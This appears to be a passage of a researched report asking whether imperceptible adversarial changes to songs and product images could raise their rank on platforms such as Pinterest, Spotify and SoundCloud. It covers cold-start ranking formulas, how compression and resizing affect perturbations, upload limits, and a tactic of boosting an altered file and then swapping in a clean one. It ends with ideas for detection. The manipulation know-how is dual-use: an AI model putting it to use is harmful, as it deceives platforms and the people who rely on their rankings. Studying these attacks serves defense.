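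Spotify says, on a page last updated in March 2026, that the most important input to its recommendations is a listener's "taste profile", which is built from what they play, skip, save and search for. The page gives genre and release date as examples of the content information Spotify uses. It does not mention audio analysis, but it is a short public explanation, so Spotify may still use the sound.

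### How Pinterest places new images

Pinterest, where over half a billion people browse and save images called Pins, has published more detail. *PinCLIP* (Beal, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that combines a Pin's image and text into one vector. When Pinterest added this vector to its ranking models, saves of all Pins rose by 0.9% to 1.8%, depending on the part of the site. Saves of Pins less than 28 days old rose by 5% to 15%.

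About 30% of Pins on Pinterest have a missing or poor title or description. For training, Beal and colleagues filled these gaps with captions that public models generated from the images. If Pinterest does the same for live Pins, altering an image could also change its caption, so the caption would not be an independent check on the image.

Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, explain how new Pins pass through the system. Pinterest receives too many uploads to try them all, so a model first predicts how often users will engage with each Pin, based on its content and on outside information such as a merchant's sales data. The system combines this prediction α with the engagement it observes:

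r = (αN + e) / (N + n)

Here n is the number of times users have seen the Pin, e is the number of times they engaged with it, and N sets the weight of the prediction. The Pins with the highest r get a trial.

Under this formula, behaviour can quickly outweigh content. Gudmundsson and colleagues do not publish N, so this example assumes that it is 100 and that a perturbation raises a Pin's predicted rate from 2% to 6% while the true rate stays at 2%. The value of r starts at 6%, falls to 4% after 100 views and two engagements, and reaches 2.4% after 900 views and 18 engagements, when most of the advantage has gone.

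New Pins also get a ranking bonus of α / √(1 + β · views), where α here sets the size of the bonus and β sets how fast it shrinks as views increase. This bonus depends only on views, so changing the image can't increase it. The final ranker for related Pins uses another version, which is larger for Pins whose features are unlike those the model has often seen. A perturbation that made a Pin's features more unusual could, in principle, raise that bonus.

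At the ranking stage, past engagement normally matters more than content. In *Warmer for Less*, Ebrahimi, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025) found that among Pins users had engaged with, Pinterest's ranking model scored new ones 8% to 14% lower than older ones. They gave content features a direct path to the model's last layers and trained the model to score new and old Pins more alike. These changes and a third change to the training increased engagement with new Pins by almost 10%. Gudmundsson and colleagues also hide some engagement data during training to make the model rely more on content. These measures help new Pins, but they probably also give more influence to anyone who can manipulate an image.

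### What happens to the file first

A perturbation has to survive whatever the platform does to the file before analysing it. SoundCloud converts each upload into up to three versions in AAC, a compressed format, at 256, 160 and 96 kilobits per second, according to its *Audio Streaming Formats*. The encoder also removes sound above about 17 kHz, which most adults can't reliably hear, according to the company's *Less Is More*. But SoundCloud must also keep a copy of the original file, because it lets artists offer that file for download. Conversion offers no protection if the recommender analyses the original, and SoundCloud does not disclose which version the recommender analyses.

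The cut at 17 kHz would not have removed the Soundpark perturbations, because the Soundpark recommender worked with 22,050 samples per second, which can only represent frequencies up to about 11 kHz. AAC could damage the perturbations only through the way it simplifies the sound below the cut, and Prinz and colleagues did not test this. The closest evidence is that the songs Duan and colleagues altered to evade copyright detection still evaded it after upload to YouTube, but those changes were often audible.

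A service may also adjust a track's loudness, which scales the music and the added noise equally and so leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged. In a system like Soundpark's, turning a song down by 3 dB lowers every frequency band by 3 dB, which shifts the average of the MFCC that measures overall level but leaves the other averages and the covariances almost unchanged. The shift could still move a song away from its hub, but an attacker could avoid this by adjusting the loudness before computing the noise. These conclusions come from the arithmetic, not an experiment.

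The platform usually has to shrink a photo to the size its network expects, for example from 896 by 896 pixels to 224 by 224 by averaging blocks of 4 by 4. If the perturbation shifts the value of each of the 16 pixels in a block up or down by 4 units at random, the average typically shifts by only 1. If it shifts them all in the same direction, the average shifts by the full 4. Resizing therefore weakens a perturbation unless it was designed to survive resizing.

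The two tests of whether such processing stops attempts at promotion had different results. JPEG compression often failed to stop Liu and Larson's attacks, while in Wang, Cao and colleagues' test, a simulated video upload removed nearly all the effect of a pixel attack. Neither test shows the effect of resizing alone, or whether an altered photo would still work after processing by a particular shop's servers.

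Duplicate checks mainly hinder attackers who upload many versions of a track. In 2025 Spotify announced a filter against "mass uploads, duplicates, SEO hacks" and artificially short tracks, according to The Quietus' *Spotify Removes 75 Million 'Spam' Tracks Amid AI Crackdown*. A faint perturbation would probably not disguise a duplicate, since Chromaprint still recognised the tracks altered to fool CLAP. But the filter would find no duplicate if a musician uploaded only the altered version of a new song.

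### What an outsider can see and try

An attacker who wants to compute a gradient needs the platform's feature extractor or something close to it. Beal and colleagues, who built Pinterest's PinCLIP, report using in-house image encoders and public text encoders. VentureBeat's *Pinterest cut AI costs 90% by gutting a frontier model's vision layer* instead describes PinCLIP as a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's public CLIP model, which would help an attacker. If the image encoder is private, a perturbation made on public CLIP would have to transfer to it, and transfer to private models gave mixed results in the attacks on shopping assistants.

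Platforms also change their extractors. Pinterest added PinCLIP alongside several older image vectors, and it regularly retrains the vectors it uses for its shopping assistant. The perturbation in an uploaded file stays the same, so an update could remove its effect even if no one had noticed the attack.

An attacker could instead upload variants of an item and watch how they rank, as Cohen and colleagues proposed. Personalised lists make this difficult. Deezer tested a system that deliberately varies the new albums it shows and can produce a different selection each time a user reloads the page. An attacker would have to average results over many page loads to distinguish the effect of a small change from this variation.

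Upload limits are another obstacle. SoundCloud considers at most 30 tracks per subscriber per day for Amplify, so the 640 uploads that Cohen and colleagues needed for one attempt would take about three weeks. On the cheaper of SoundCloud's two advertised plans, which allows two boosts a month, the same uploads would take almost 27 years. Even then, SoundCloud shows the songs to about 100 strangers and doesn't tell the artist where the songs rank.

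SoundCloud lets subscribers replace a track's audio without losing its play counts, up to three times a month on the cheaper plan and without limit on the other. A musician could upload an altered version to attract the first listeners, then replace it with a clean one, leaving no trace of the alteration in the public file. Liu and Larson discussed freezing product photos to prevent this kind of swap. SoundCloud does not disclose whether it analyses the replacement audio.

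### When listeners skip and shoppers scroll past

The studies of Soundpark, product photos and ranked lists measured an item's rank before anyone had reacted to it. On a live platform, users' reactions also affect the ranking. Spotify tracks when listeners don't engage with a song and uses this in later recommendations. Pinterest stops promoting a new Pin if even an optimistic estimate of its engagement rate falls below a threshold. A Pin that gets enough engagement moves to the main collection.

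A perturbation could therefore have a lasting effect on an item that people like once they see it. Suppose a Pin needs 50 saves to graduate (Pinterest keeps the real number secret), and 2% of viewers save it. With 500 views, it gets 10 saves and fails. If a perturbation raises its views to 3,000, it gets 60 saves and graduates, and its exposure then depends on genuine engagement. A Pin that only 0.5% of viewers save would get 15 saves from 3,000 views and still fail.

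The attack itself may lower that percentage, because a song altered to resemble a hub or a hit reaches people who like the hub or the hit, and they may not be interested in how the song actually sounds. Failure can also affect an account's later uploads. In Pinterest's first version of the selection step, the starting estimate for a new Pin depended on overall engagement with that provider's content, so a seller who repeatedly promoted unpopular Pins would have made it harder for later Pins to be selected.

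### Looking for real cases

Two brief news searches, one for songs and one for product photos, found no documented case of anyone using imperceptible changes to gain rank on a live platform. Journalists and platforms report much cruder abuse. River (2026), in *Spotify Removes Over 50 Million AI 'Slop and Spam' Tracks*, covers Spotify's report on the first year of its new rules. Maiberg (2026), in *I Hijacked a Real Artist's Spotify with AI Music*, describes how easy it was to place AI-generated songs on another musician's page.

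Online shops, too, are concerned with visible fakes. Etsy now requires sellers to include at least one unaltered photo of the real item in every listing (Rijo, 2026, *Etsy forces sellers to show one unaltered photo in every listing*). Adding an adversarial perturbation to that photo would break the rule as worded, but a moderator could not detect it by looking at the photo.

The lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody does this. A successful attack looks like an ordinary song or photo that happens to do well, and outsiders have no original to compare it with. If someone thought there was a 20% chance that the practice existed, and a 5% chance that it would have made the news if it did, the lack of reports should lower their estimate only to about 19%.

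The existence of easier methods is a better reason to doubt that the practice is common. Through Spotify's Discovery Mode, artists and labels can openly pay a commission on the resulting streams for a higher chance of recommendation. Spammers can upload thousands of generated tracks, which takes less skill than computing a perturbation. An attacker who uses a perturbation may also never find out whether it worked.

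Platforms could look for manipulation themselves, since they have the uploaded files, the feature vectors and the ranking history. They could test whether some items lose far more rank than others after mild compression or a change of encoder. They could then examine those files, though such a drop would not prove manipulation.
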